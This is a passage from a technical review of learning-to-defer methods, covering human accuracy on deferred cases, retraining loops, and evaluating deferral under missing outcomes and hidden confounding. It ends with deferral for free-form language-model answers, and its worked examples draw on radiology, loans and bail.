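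Pesenti and colleagues also found that in the lopsided sets, but not in the balanced one, a switch from one answer to the other was more likely to be wrong after a longer run of identical answers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same pattern would appear if people ignored their earlier answers. In the set with 90% smooth galaxies, longer runs are more likely to be runs of "smooth", so the next switch is more likely to be to "non-smooth", which is usually wrong in that set. If each answer were independent of the previous ones, the accuracy of switches would fall from about 64% after a single answer to 53% after a run of three.

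People may also have judged each galaxy by comparison with the others. A galaxy with a little structure may look non-smooth among very smooth ones. The experiment cannot separate this explanation from the test-taker's effect. Practice and fatigue are less likely explanations, since accuracy did not change significantly over the three blocks of 50 images. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, but did not test this.

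### What the system tells the human

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied how information about the model affects human accuracy. They asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person saw 80 photographs, all of which the model had deferred. For 20 of them, the person received no information about the model. For the others, the person saw that the model had deferred, what it predicted, or both.

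People were right 58.4% of the time with no information and 61.9% when they saw only that the model had deferred. Showing the model's prediction reduced accuracy in both cases. The reported averages imply accuracy of about 57% without the deferral message and 59% with it.

Wrong predictions lowered people's accuracy more than correct ones raised it. Compared with no information, seeing only the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs that the model classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on the rest. Bondi and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between human and model errors. Without seeing the predictions, people already agreed with the model on 69.6% of the photographs it got right but only 44.9% of those it got wrong, so correct predictions could change a smaller share of answers.

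Bondi and colleagues selected these photographs so that the model was right on exactly half of them. If the gains and losses stayed the same, showing the model's predictions would improve human accuracy only if the model was right on more than 63% of deferred photographs. It was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred, so showing its predictions would still have reduced human accuracy by about 0.7 points.

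Bondi and colleagues suggest that the deferral message helped because people concentrated harder on photographs they expected to be difficult. But each person saw photographs both with and without the message, so some of the difference may come from people paying less attention to those without it. In a real deferral system, people would see only deferred cases, so there would be no such contrast.

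Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, avoided this problem by using separate groups. They asked 196 people to classify distorted photographs into 16 classes. Two groups received photographs that a system had deferred by comparing confidences, but only one of these groups knew this. A third group received photographs drawn at random.

| Group | Accuracy | Satisfaction, out of 5 | Confidence in own ability, out of 7 |
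|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred, told | 84.5% | 3.65 | 5.29 |
| Deferred, not told | 83.7% | 3.62 | 5.37 |
| Random photographs | 67.1% | 3.35 | 4.63 |

Knowing about the deferral made no significant difference to any of these measures. People who received deferred photographs were much more accurate and somewhat more satisfied than those who received random ones. Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the gain in accuracy to greater confidence. But the system had chosen photographs that people tend to classify well, and easier photographs would make people both more accurate and more confident. The experiment therefore does not show that deferral improves anyone's accuracy on a given photograph. It does show that deferred cases need not be hard for people, even though the model would have been right on only 60% of them.

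### Would professionals react the same way?

All three experiments used members of the public recruited online, and those who classified galaxies had seen only twelve examples and four practice images. A radiologist has years of training and knows that most chest X-rays do not show a collapsed lung, so a long run of X-rays without one should not seem suspicious. The test-taker's effect may well be smaller in a hospital for this reason.

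Professionals' accuracy can also change with the mix of cases. Pesenti and colleagues cite studies that found the prevalence effect in trained airport screeners and in breast cancer screening. In those studies, professionals did worse on the rare class. Deferral might therefore help a radiologist find collapsed lungs if it raises the share of films that show them from 3% to 12–16%.

Bondi and colleagues also gave their test to two experts who worked with the Serengeti photographs. Both did better when they saw that the model had deferred, but two people are too few for a firm conclusion. A hospital would have to measure its own radiologists' accuracy on the mix of films its deferral rule sends them, with the information its system displays.

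### When retraining goes round in circles

If human accuracy depends on the deferral rule, retraining the rule on new data can make it switch back and forth. As an invented example, suppose a model is right on 75% of the films on which it suspects a collapsed lung, and nearly all of these films do show one. The radiologist is right on 80% of these films when they come mixed with others, but on only 70% when the system sends nothing else.

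At first, the radiologist reads a random sample of all films. The hospital measures the radiologist's accuracy on the suspect films as 0.80 and trains a rule that defers those films to the radiologist. The model does better on the other films, so the radiologist now receives only suspect ones, and the radiologist's accuracy on them falls to 0.70. The hospital retrains on the new readings, and the new rule leaves the suspect films to the model. The radiologist goes back to reading a random sample as a quality check and again scores 0.80 on the suspect films, so the next retraining restores the first rule.

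Every estimate in this loop is accurate and calibrated for the rule in use when the hospital collected the data. But the system's accuracy on suspect films alternates between 0.70 and 0.75 and never reaches 0.80, and always leaving those films to the model would be better.

*Performative Prediction* (2020) studies models that change the data they are later trained on. It calls a model stable if it has the lowest possible loss on the data that its own use produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. Similarly, a deferral policy is stable if it is optimal for the human accuracy that it produces. Apart from ties, this means

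r(x) = 1 exactly when a_r(x) ≥ max_y η_y(x)

In the example, neither deferring all the suspect films nor keeping all of them is stable. A policy that defers some of them at random could be. Suppose the radiologist's accuracy falls steadily from 0.80 to 0.70 as the share s of suspect films that the system defers rises from 0 to 1. The system's accuracy on suspect films is then

s · (0.80 − 0.10 · s) + (1 − s) · 0.75

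At s = 0.5, the radiologist and the model are both right 75% of the time, so retraining gives no reason to change the policy. But this stable policy is no more accurate than the model alone, and it uses the radiologist's time. The best share is s = 0.25, where the radiologist's accuracy is 0.775 and the system's is 0.756. At that share the radiologist is more accurate than the model, so retraining would defer more films and the policy isn't stable. Retraining doesn't account for the fact that each additional film makes the radiologist less accurate on the others.

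Several stable policies can also exist. Suppose the radiologist instead improves with practice, and is right on 80% of suspect films when reading all of them but only 70% when rarely seeing one. Deferring all suspect films is stable, with 80% accuracy, and so is deferring none, with the model's 75% accuracy. A hospital that starts with the second policy would never discover the first by retraining. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (2024) describes a similar problem for models that learn from human decisions influenced by earlier models. Such a system can have several stable points, some further from the truth than others.

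*Performative Prediction* proves that repeated retraining converges if the data do not change too much in response to the model and the loss meets certain conditions. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) finds that it can also converge when the model's influence is strong, if some factor in the outcomes does not depend on the model and training includes suitable regularisation or normalisation. A deferral rule with a hard threshold is a difficult case, because a small change in estimated accuracy can move a whole group of films between the model and the human.

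The hospital can compare whole policies instead of relying on retraining. It could defer different shares of films on randomly chosen days and count the system's errors under each. This takes longer than estimating accuracy film by film, but it includes the effect of each policy on the radiologist.

### Choosing what the expert sees

Information can change an expert's accuracy, so *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* studies systems that choose the information as well as the expert. For each case, the system chooses an expert and at most one source of "advice", such as a document or a patient's earlier X-ray, before it knows what the source contains. Each pair's score is the expert's expected error with that source, plus fees for the expert and the source. The optimal rule finds the advice option, including no advice, with the lowest score for each expert, and then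 picks the expert with the lowest score.

Suppose fetching an old X-ray costs 0.03 and the radiologists' time is free.

| | Error without old X-ray | Error with old X-ray | Lowest total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12, without |
| Second radiologist | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.08, with |

Ordinary deferral would choose the first radiologist. With advice, the system should choose the second and fetch the old X-ray.

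The paper proves that one obvious loss for learning this rule, which multiplies a term for choosing the expert by a term for choosing the advice, is not Bayes-consistent. In one of its examples, the first expert has a cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while the second has a cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. But at the minimum of one version of this loss, the score for each expert depends on 2 · √(cost without advice × cost with advice), which is 0.60 for the first expert and 0.40 for the second. The system therefore picks the second expert, because the first expert's score includes the high cost of using advice that the system should not have given them.

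The paper's own method uses one expert, answering without advice, as a reference. It estimates how often the reference is wrong, and how often each pair of expert and source is wrong when the reference is right and when it is wrong. For example, if the reference is wrong on 20% of cases, and a pair is wrong on 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, the pair's error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. Every training case includes the reference's answer, so cases with missing advice still help with the estimates.

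In tests on checking factual claims and detecting fraud, this method had the lowest average loss at every advice fee when all the advice was available in training. It did slightly better than a loss that treats each pair as a separate action, for example 0.576 compared with 0.584 on factual claims. All the experts were models, so the tests do not show how people would respond to the advice.

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, did test people, but in a system where the human decides every case. The system chooses only whether to show extra information, such as a model's prediction. The value of showing it is

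(human's chance of error without it) − (human's chance of error with it)

The optimal policy shows the information where this value is positive. If it can show the information only a limited number of times, it starts with the cases where the value is largest. The same person can't answer a case for the first time both with and without the information, so Giacchetta and colleagues estimate the error rates with and without it from different people.

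In recorded answers about whether emails were fraudulent, human accuracy fell from about 0.79 with no predictions shown to 0.76 when the prediction was always shown. The learned policy reached about 0.81 when it could show the prediction for up to 30% of emails. A policy that showed it for the emails on which a classifier was least certain never did better than showing no predictions, because the prediction doesn't necessarily help with difficult emails.

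Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two experiments with 545 people. For some participants, the learned policy determined when the information appeared, and the others could request it themselves. On distorted photographs, people were more accurate with the learned policy (0.80 compared with 0.77). On emails, there was no significant difference (0.82 compared with 0.83). The same information can have a different effect depending on whether people requested it. They followed the model's prediction about an email 96% of the time when they had requested it, but only 85% when the system showed it unasked.

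*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (2023) contrasts policies that learn from each person's responses with fixed ones. Learning could help when people differ in how they use advice. But Giacchetta and colleagues' method assumes that a person's answer depends only on the information shown for the current case. If a wrong prediction on one email makes someone ignore a correct one on the next, the method will overestimate the value of showing the correct one.

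## Evaluating deferral when outcomes are missing

To compare deferral policies by counting errors, an evaluator needs the right answer to each case and the answer each party would have given. Records of past decisions often lack both. The true outcome may be missing because the decision prevented anyone from observing it. If a bank refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. The records may also lack the answer of the party that the system did not consult. If a model approved a loan without consulting the loan officer, the bank has no record of what the officer would have decided.

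The bank can usually get the model's missing answers by running the model on old applications, but the officer has to spend time reviewing applications to supply theirs. Even with both sets of answers, the bank doesn't know whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### Selective labels

Data have selective labels when someone's decision determines whether the outcome becomes visible. Lakkaraju and colleagues studied how to evaluate predictive models on such data in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A standard example is bail, which Kleinberg and colleagues studied in 2018. We learn whether a defendant would miss a court date only if a judge releases them (*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, 2022). Leitão and colleagues argue that learning to defer cannot handle selective labels because it needs true labels to assess the human's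 answers.

Ignoring the missing outcomes can make a poor decision-maker look perfect. Suppose a loan officer approves only the 10 safest of 100 applicants, and all 10 repay. The officer was right in every case where the outcome is known. But if 80 of the 90 refused applicants would also have repaid, the officer was right about only 20 of the 100.

Evaluating only on cases with known outcomes can also favour the worse of two deferral rules. Suppose a bank tests two rules on 1,000 old applications, but knows the outcomes only for the loans it granted. A model and a loan officer who had no part in those decisions have since predicted whether each applicant would repay. In day-to-day work, the officer has time for half of all applications.

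| Applicants | Number | Loans granted | Model right | Officer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established customers | 500 | 450 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| New customers | 500 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Rule A sends established customers to the officer, and rule B sends new ones. Over all 1,000 applications, rule B has an accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.75 for rule A, because the officer's advantage over the model is larger for new customers. On the 500 loans with visible outcomes, however, rule A scores 0.870 and rule B 0.836, because 90% of those loans went to established customers.

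Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each visible outcome as 1 divided by the chance of seeing it. Let s_i be 1 if the outcome of case i is visible and 0 otherwise, and let p(x) be the chance that it is visible for an applicant with data x. The estimated accuracy is

(1/n) Σ_i s_i · 1{system right on case i} / p(x_i)

Each established customer's loan counts 1/0.9, or about 1.1 times, and each new customer's loan counts 10 times. For rule A, the officer is right on 405 of the visible loans to established customers and the model is right on 30 of those to new customers, so the estimate is (405/0.9 + 30/0.1)/1,000 = 0.75. The same calculation gives 0.82 for rule B. The missing outcomes raise the standard error for rule B from 1.2 to about 3 percentage points, because the 50 loans to new customers have to represent 500 applicants.

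### When weighting fails

The correction needs two assumptions. The first is overlap, which means that p(x) is above zero for every kind of applicant. If the bank has never lent to new customers, no weight can make up for the missing loans. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that overlap is rarely a reasonable assumption with selective labels. If people can easily see that an applicant should be refused, applicants like that never get a loan, so they don't appear in the data.

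Overlap also fails if the bank wants to evaluate the officer who made the original decisions. The bank then sees outcomes only for applications that this officer approved, so the data cannot show how often the officer's refusals were right.

The second assumption is that there are no hidden confounders. Among applicants with the same x, the decision to grant the loan must be unrelated to whether the applicant would repay and to what the officer now predicts. Suppose the bank's staff had interviewed the new customers and lent to the most convincing 10%. Of these, 90% repaid, but only 60% of the others would have. A model that predicts repayment for every new customer would appear 90% accurate, even after weighting. Its true accuracy is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.63.

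*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes the same distinction when evaluating algorithms against human decisions. If the decision-maker may have seen information that isn't in the recorded data, the paper derives only a range of possible results, and only for certain loss functions. To get a single result, it assumes overlap and no hidden confounders.

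### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, contraction, can be used despite hidden confounders because some judges release more people than others. It works when the court assigns defendants to judges at random, so that judges' caseloads are alike on average.

Suppose each judge handles 1,000 defendants. The most lenient judge releases 900. A stricter judge releases 700, of whom 105 miss their court date. To test a model at the stricter judge's release rate, an evaluator takes the lenient judge's 900 released defendants, whose outcomes are all known, and removes the 200 that the model rates as riskiest. If 70 of the remaining 700 missed their court date, the model's failure rate is 7% of the 1,000 defendants, compared with 10.5% for the stricter judge.

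The comparison favours the model slightly, because the lenient judge has already removed 100 defendants, perhaps for reasons that the model could not see. If the model would have released 30 of them in place of 30 others, it could have as many as 100 failures. That is still fewer than the stricter judge's 105, but a smaller lead could disappear. Contraction also cannot evaluate a model that releases more than 90% of defendants, since no judge in the data did so.

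Contraction is only a partial solution for deferral systems because it evaluates a model that decides every case. Evaluating a deferral system also requires a human decision on each case it defers. The lenient judge released all 900 of these defendants, and the data do not show what a stricter judge would have decided for any of them.

### Missing answers from the model or the human

In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues handle missing answers by treating deferral like a medical treatment. Each case has two "potential outcomes". T(1) is 1 if the human would be right and 0 if not, and T(0) is defined the same way for the model. The effect of deferring the case is T(1) − T(0). The method requires the true label of every case it uses, so it does not solve the selective-labels problem.

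If the model's answers to the deferred cases are available, both potential outcomes are visible for those cases. One can then average the differences to get the effect on the deferred set:

E[ T(1) − T(0) | r(x) = 1 ]

Multiplying the effect of deferring on the deferred cases by the share of cases deferred gives the gain in system accuracy over the model alone. In the hospital example with one radiologist, the optimal rule defers the unusual films, where the effect is 0.18. These are 25% of all films, so system accuracy rises by 0.045. The two figures differ only by the share deferred, although Palomba and colleagues argue that accuracy alone does not measure the effect of deferring. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system would probably care more about the total gain.

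Working case by case makes it possible to look at subgroups. In the hospital example, the confidence rule has an average effect of 0.075 on the films it defers, but this average hides a loss of 0.10 on the misleading ones.

Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferral methods on a synthetic dataset and four real ones, at coverages from 0% to 90%. The table shows how deferring affected accuracy for the most accurate method on each dataset.

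| Data | All cases deferred | 10% of cases deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.095 | 0.417 |
| CIFAR10H | 0.019 | 0.265 |
| Hate speech | 0.019 | 0.295 |
| Galaxies | Negative | 0.096, not significant |

On chest X-rays, the largest effect was 0.209, when the system deferred 20% of them. The effects grow as the systems defer less, as they should if the deferral scores rank the cases sensibly. On hate speech, the human was 1.9 points more accurate than the model overall, but 29.5 points more accurate on the 10% of tweets that the system ranked highest for deferral. Deferring that 10% therefore raised system accuracy by about 3 points.

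On the chest X-rays, deferral raised accuracy by up to 0.262 for men, while the effects for women were smaller and not significant. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral benefits male patients but not female ones, but the data do not support so strong a conclusion. The test set had only about 880 films, so at most coverages few women's films were deferred, and an effect that is not significant in a small group may still be real.

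### Estimating the effect at the threshold

Sometimes the model's answers to the deferred cases are missing too, for example because the system's owner will not disclose them to an auditor. More often, the human's answers are missing for the cases the model kept. This matters when a hospital wants to know whether to defer more. In both situations, each case has an answer from one party only.

Palomba and colleagues then use a regression discontinuity design, which economists often use to evaluate policies with a sharp cut-off. Most deferral systems give each case a score and defer those above a threshold. Cases just above the threshold are nearly identical to those just below it, but the former go to the human and the latter to the model. If the human is right on 83% of the cases just above and the model on 75% of those just below, deferring at the threshold raises accuracy by 8 percentage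 points.

This works if each party's accuracy changes smoothly with the score near the threshold. Nobody can check that directly, because each party's answers are missing on one side of the threshold. Warning signs include an unusual number of cases just above the threshold, a jump there in something deferral cannot affect (such as patients' ages), and similar jumps in accuracy at scores where the deferral decision does not change. The framework also assumes that deferring one case does not affect the answer to another. This assumption would fail if deferred cases tired a radiologist. It would also fail for the people who classified galaxies less accurately when most of the images belonged to one class.

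On the synthetic data, the local effects matched theory. The effect was −0.356 at 20% coverage, where the system deferred too much, and 0.485 at 60%, where it deferred too little. It was not significant at 40% and 50%, where the system was most accurate. On real data, most of the local effects were not significant, partly because few test cases lie near any one threshold. An exception was RealizableSurrogate on hate speech, whose effect of 0.348 at 90% coverage suggests that the system should have deferred more tweets.

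Deferral can be useful even when its local effect is zero. If there is no fee for deferring, the ideal threshold is where the human and the model are equally accurate. Suppose the human's advantage falls steadily from 0.40 on the highest-scoring cases to zero at the threshold. Deferring then raises accuracy on the deferred cases by 0.20 on average, although the local effect is zero. If there is a fee, the local effect at the best threshold should equal it. The local effect can therefore help a hospital decide whether to move the threshold a little, but not whether to keep the system. If different sites or periods have used different thresholds, one can also estimate the effects for scores between those thresholds, under further assumptions.

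### Learning from rewards

A bank can avoid the problem of missing labels by measuring profit instead of accuracy. A refused loan has a known profit of zero, whether or not the applicant would have repaid it. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2021) train deferral systems on rewards of this kind in *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback*. "Bandit feedback" means that the data contain the reward for the chosen action but not for the alternatives.

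Suppose a human made all the past decisions. Let r_i be the reward for action a_i in case i, and let π₀(a|x) be how often the human took action a in cases like x. The model takes action a with probability π(a|x), and the router defers with probability d(x). One can estimate the system's average reward as

(1/n) Σ_i [ d(x_i) · r_i + (1 − d(x_i)) · r_i · π(a_i|x_i) / π₀(a_i|x_i) ]

The first term is the human's reward. The second uses inverse-probability weighting to estimate the reward the model's decisions would have produced. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) describes a two-stage version that first trains the model's policy and then trains a router that defers when d(x) is above 0.5.

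The weighting assumes no hidden confounders, which rules out the main reason to defer, namely that the human has useful information the model lacks. A human who acts only on x cannot do better than the best possible model, so deferral would help only if the model in use is worse than that. If the human does have such information, the weighted estimate of the model's reward is biased.

As an invented example, suppose the model can't distinguish between 100 applicants, but half of them have a firm job offer that only the loan officer learns about. A repaid loan earns 1 unit and a default loses 4.

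| | Job offer | No job offer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Would repay | 95% | 60% |
| Officer approves | 80% | 20% |
| Average profit per loan | 0.75 | −1.00 |

The officer approves 40 applicants with an offer and 10 without, for an expected profit of 40 × 0.75 − 10 × 1.00 = 20. Since the officer approves half of the applicants, weighting counts each approved loan twice, which gives an estimated profit of 40 for approving everyone. The system therefore keeps these applications and approves them all. The estimate is too high because the approved loans were unusually safe, and approving everyone actually loses 12.5.

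If the officer ignored the job offers and approved half of each group, the weighted estimate would be correct. But the officer would then lose 6.25, and the model could do better by refusing everyone. The officer is worth consulting because of the job offers, but using them also makes the estimate wrong.

### Limiting the effect of hidden information

Several methods assume that hidden information exists but has a limited effect on the human's decisions. Let e(x) be the share of applicants with data x whom the officer approves, and e(x, u) the share among those who also have hidden information u. The "marginal sensitivity model" assumes that

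1/Λ ≤ [ e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u)) ] / [ e(x) / (1 − e(x)) ] ≤ Λ

so hidden information can multiply or divide the odds of approval by at most Λ. If Λ = 1, there is no hidden confounding. In the loan example, the overall odds of approval are 1, and they are 4 with a job offer and 1/4 without one, so the true Λ is 4.

In this example, 12% of the loans the officer approved default. For a given Λ, the default rate among refused applicants could be up to Λ times higher or lower.

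| Assumed Λ | Default rate among refused applicants | Profit from approving all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 40 |
| 1.5 | 8% to 18% | 25 to 50 |
| 2 | 6% to 24% | 10 to 55 |
| 4 | 3% to 48% | −50 to 62.5 |

The value of deferring has no such uncertainty if the same officer will receive the deferred cases, because it is the profit that officer has been making, which is 20. A cautious bank would defer when the model's worst-case profit is below 20, which happens here once Λ is above about 1.7. The bank cannot determine Λ from the data, so someone has to judge how much the officer knows that the bank does not record.

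Gao and Yin (2025) optimise the worst case over all weights that a chosen Λ allows. *When to Act and When to Ask* (Ghoummaid and Shalit, 2024) instead extends Mozannar and Sontag's loss, using a causal model to estimate costs that remain valid under limited hidden confounding.

In *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that Gao and Yin's weights can be unstable and that Ghoummaid and Shalit's costs depend too much on chance. In their example, a patient's average outcome would be between 5 and 15 without treatment and between 8 and 18 with it. Under Ghoummaid and Shalit's method, the cost of deferring is −12 if the patient's recorded outcome is 17, but −4 if it is 9.

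Li and colleagues' own target uses only the two intervals. The probability of deferring is the length of their overlap divided by the total length they cover, here 7/13 or 0.54. The probabilities of the two actions depend on the midpoints of the intervals and move closer to one half when the intervals are wide. Here they are 0.39 for no treatment and 0.61 for treatment. A network learns to reproduce these three numbers with the asymmetric softmax, and the system chooses the option with the largest one. In this example it would treat the patient, even though the overlap is more than half of the total length.

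The target is stable, but it doesn't measure how well the expert performs, so two experts with very different skills could produce the same overlap. Li and colleagues' method therefore has the same weakness as a confidence rule. A single outcome is noisy, as they say, but the average outcome of similar past patients is direct evidence of what deferring would achieve.

The loan example shows how this can go wrong. Refusing always yields zero profit, so its interval is a single point and the overlap has no length. With Λ set to its true value of 4, the target therefore gives deferring a probability of zero. It also slightly favours approving everyone, because the midpoint of the range from −50 to 62.5 is above zero. Li and colleagues compare against a simpler rule that defers whenever the better action is in doubt. That rule would send these applicants to the officer.

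In Li and colleagues' experiments, their method did better than nearly all the other learned policies. On synthetic data, where the true Λ was about 12, it stayed accurate when they assumed a very different value, while the methods of Gao and Yin and of Ghoummaid and Shalit got much worse. On IHDP, a dataset with real background data and simulated outcomes, it deferred less than a third as often as Ghoummaid and Shalit's method. But the experts were simulated, and both actions had uncertain outcomes, whereas the outcome of refusing a loan is known. Li and colleagues also prove a bound on the system's loss relative to the best policy according to their target, which may not be the best policy overall.

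### Collecting the missing data

The most reliable remedy is to make some decisions at random. The bank could grant loans to a random sample of the applicants its officer refused. In the example with job offers, 33% of these applicants would default, so each loan would lose 0.65 units on average. Estimating the default rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence would take about 340 loans, which would lose about 220 units in total.

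Choosing at random who decides is cheaper. The bank randomly assigns each application to the officer or the model and compares their average profits. The bank doesn't need to know what refused applicants would have done, and hidden information cannot bias the comparison because it doesn't affect who decides. With about 425 applications on each side, the bank would have an 80% chance of detecting the officer's advantage over a model that approves everyone. Giving half of the applications to the model would cost about 138 units.

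Palomba and colleagues consider random deferral impractical and unethical. That seems right when either the model or the human would clearly diagnose the patient better. The objection is weaker when the two are estimated to perform about equally well, because neither choice then puts the patient at a clear disadvantage. Randomizing only these cases makes the experiment cheaper and safer, but it provides no evidence about the others.

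Waiting is an easier option when the outcome will eventually appear. A cancer that a radiologist missed may show up later, and the British data for CoDoC's main test included cancers confirmed within 39 months. But after three years the software and the readers may have changed, so the result may not apply to the current system. Waiting does not help with refused loans or detained defendants, because the outcome never occurs.

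A panel of experts can supply labels much sooner. Having three radiologists read each of 1,000 films requires 3,000 readings, which makes sense when the film contains the answer. But a panel of loan officers can only guess whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative that uses decisions the organisation already has. Where experts consistently agree, their decision can stand in for the missing outcome. This covers applicants whom every expert refuses, which weighting cannot do because none of their outcomes are visible. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested the idea in simulations based on calls to a child maltreatment hotline, where the outcome was visible only if a worker decided to investigate. Hiding the outcomes of the other calls from the training data made every method less accurate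 except one that only predicted the human decision, and the drop was particularly large for a method modelled on Madras and colleagues'. Combining the visible outcomes with the experts' consistent decisions worked best, except in a setting that the paper identifies as the method's failure mode.

Experts can agree and still be wrong. If all the loan officers refuse applicants from a neighbourhood where most people would repay, the filled-in labels mark every refusal as correct. The system then learns to refuse these applicants too, and only granting some of them loans would reveal the mistake.

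## Deferring free-form answers from language models

Every loss function so far applies to a network with one output for each possible answer. This doesn't work for a language model that writes replies to patients' questions. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^90 possible replies of 20 tokens, far too many to list as labels alongside deferral.

Free-form answers are also hard to grade. Two good answers may not share a sentence, so comparing an answer word for word with a reference is unreliable. An answer can also be partly good, such as one that describes a treatment accurately but leaves out a side effect. The probability a model assigns to its text is a poor measure of its confidence in the answer, because the model may spread its probability over many ways of phrasing the same answer.

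### The rule for graded answers

Let q(x, s) be the quality of text s as an answer to prompt x, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model would write u and the human would write v, the system should defer when

E[ q(x, v) | x ] − c > E[ q(x, u) | x ]

where c is the fee for the human's time, measured in units of quality. If quality can only be 0 or 1, the two averages are the chances that the human and the model are right, and this is the earlier rule for a fixed classifier. A system that generates the model's answer before deciding can also use that answer to estimate its quality.

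As an invented example, suppose a hospital's model answers patients' questions, and a reply from a doctor has a fee of 0.10.

| Questions about | Model's quality | Doctor's quality | Doctor's advantage | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 | Model |
| Medicines | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.15 | Doctor |

The hospital can estimate the model's quality by having people grade the model's replies to old questions. Estimating the doctor's quality takes more work, because doctors first have to write replies to the same questions. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much work. It collected tasks from 44 occupations, each with a finished piece of work by a professional, and had other professionals compare that work with models' output. A task took a professional seven hours on average, and each comparison took a grader over an hour.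 At those rates, 500 tasks would need about 3,500 hours of work and more than 500 hours of grading.

Comparisons show which answer is better but not by how much, and the deferral rule depends on the size of the difference. Suppose the doctor's reply is better than the model's by 0.05 on 60% of questions and worse by 0.30 on the other 40%. The doctor wins most comparisons, but the doctor's average quality is 0.09 lower than the model's.

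### When the grader is biased

If a grader overrates the model's answers by b_m and the human's by b_h, the system defers only when the human's true advantage exceeds c + b_m − b_h. Equal biases cancel, but a grader that favours the model's style has the same effect as a higher fee. In the hospital example, overrating the model's replies by 0.06 shrinks the doctor's measured advantage on medicines from 0.15 to 0.09, which is below the fee, so the model would answer these questions too.

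Agreement between graders does not reveal this kind of bias. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The extra disagreements could be random, which would do little harm on average, or they could mostly favour one side.

Human graders can be biased too if they recognise who wrote an answer. Patwardhan and colleagues removed names from the files but note that style could still reveal which model wrote an answer. For example, Claude models often wrote in the first person. In *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026), 21 people, mostly librarians and data managers, guessed whether a person or a model had written each plan. Three recognised the GPT plans as machine-written, and 15 recognised the Llama plans. A prejudice against machine-written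 text would therefore affect some models much more than others.

### Scoring the prompt or the finished answer

The simplest design adds a post-hoc scorer to a finished language model. The scorer chooses only between keeping and deferring, so it does not need a list of possible answers. The post-hoc loss that Narasimhan and colleagues proposed for classification carries over if the shortfall in quality replaces each error:

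(1 − q(x, u)) · log(1 + exp(−s)) + (c + 1 − q(x, v)) · log(1 + exp(s))

Here s is the scorer's output, and the system defers when s is positive. At the minimum, s is positive exactly when the human's expected quality minus the fee is higher than the model's expected quality.

A scorer that reads only the prompt can send a question to the doctor before the model has written anything, but it cannot detect that the model has misread that question. A scorer that reads the finished answer may be able to. Using the probability the model assigned to its answer takes less computation, but this probability falls with length. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a 20-token answer has 0.12. Averaging over tokens removes this effect, but the average still measures how predictable the wording is rather than how good the answer is.

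### Extractive question answering

Some text tasks do have a finite set of answers. In extractive question answering, the answer must be a passage copied from a given document, so the system needs to choose only a start position and an end position. Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Query Allocation in Extractive QA with LLMs*, use this to apply learning to defer. For each position, the cost of choosing expert j is

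α_j · 1{expert j's position is wrong} + β_j

where α_j is the weight of an error and β_j is the fee. The rule adds the expected costs for the two positions and sends the question to whoever has the lowest total. A small network with 4.39 million parameters, 0.35% of the size of the main language model, reads the question and the document and learns this rule from a Bayes-consistent surrogate loss.

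Two experts can have the same average total of start and end errors but give wrong answers at different rates. Suppose one expert always finds the start and never the end, while another finds each with probability 0.5, independently. Both make one error on average, so the rule ranks them equally. But the first never gives a completely correct answer, while the second does 25% of the time.

The experts in the tests were two specialised language models, not people, and the main model was a small Llama model that could run on a phone. On three standard datasets, the system was about as accurate as a larger Llama model while using at most a quarter of the computation. Montreuil and colleagues also compared their method with three earlier routers, using a single expert. With no fee, all four methods answered 84.2% of questions exactly right. With a fee of 0.25, their method scored 12.16 exact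 matches per unit of cost, and the others scored about 3.4. This ratio can rise even when answers get worse, if the cost falls faster.

A person could serve as the expert here by highlighting a passage, but the method does not help when the expert has to write the answer.

### Deferring part of an answer

Because a long answer may be wrong in only one place, *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (Rayan and Tewari, 2025) lets the system defer part of it to an expert, in one of two ways.

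In token-level deferral, the system decides before each token whether the model or the expert supplies it. The model then continues from whatever text exists, including the expert's tokens. Let l_j be the loss if the model supplies token j, c_j the cost if the expert does, and r_j the deferral score. The training loss averages this over all tokens:

l_j · φ(r_j) + c_j · φ(−r_j)

With φ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)), this is the post-hoc loss above, applied once per token. Each term counts only the error on that token, so a wrong early word that causes errors in the rest of the text has no more weight than a wrong last word.

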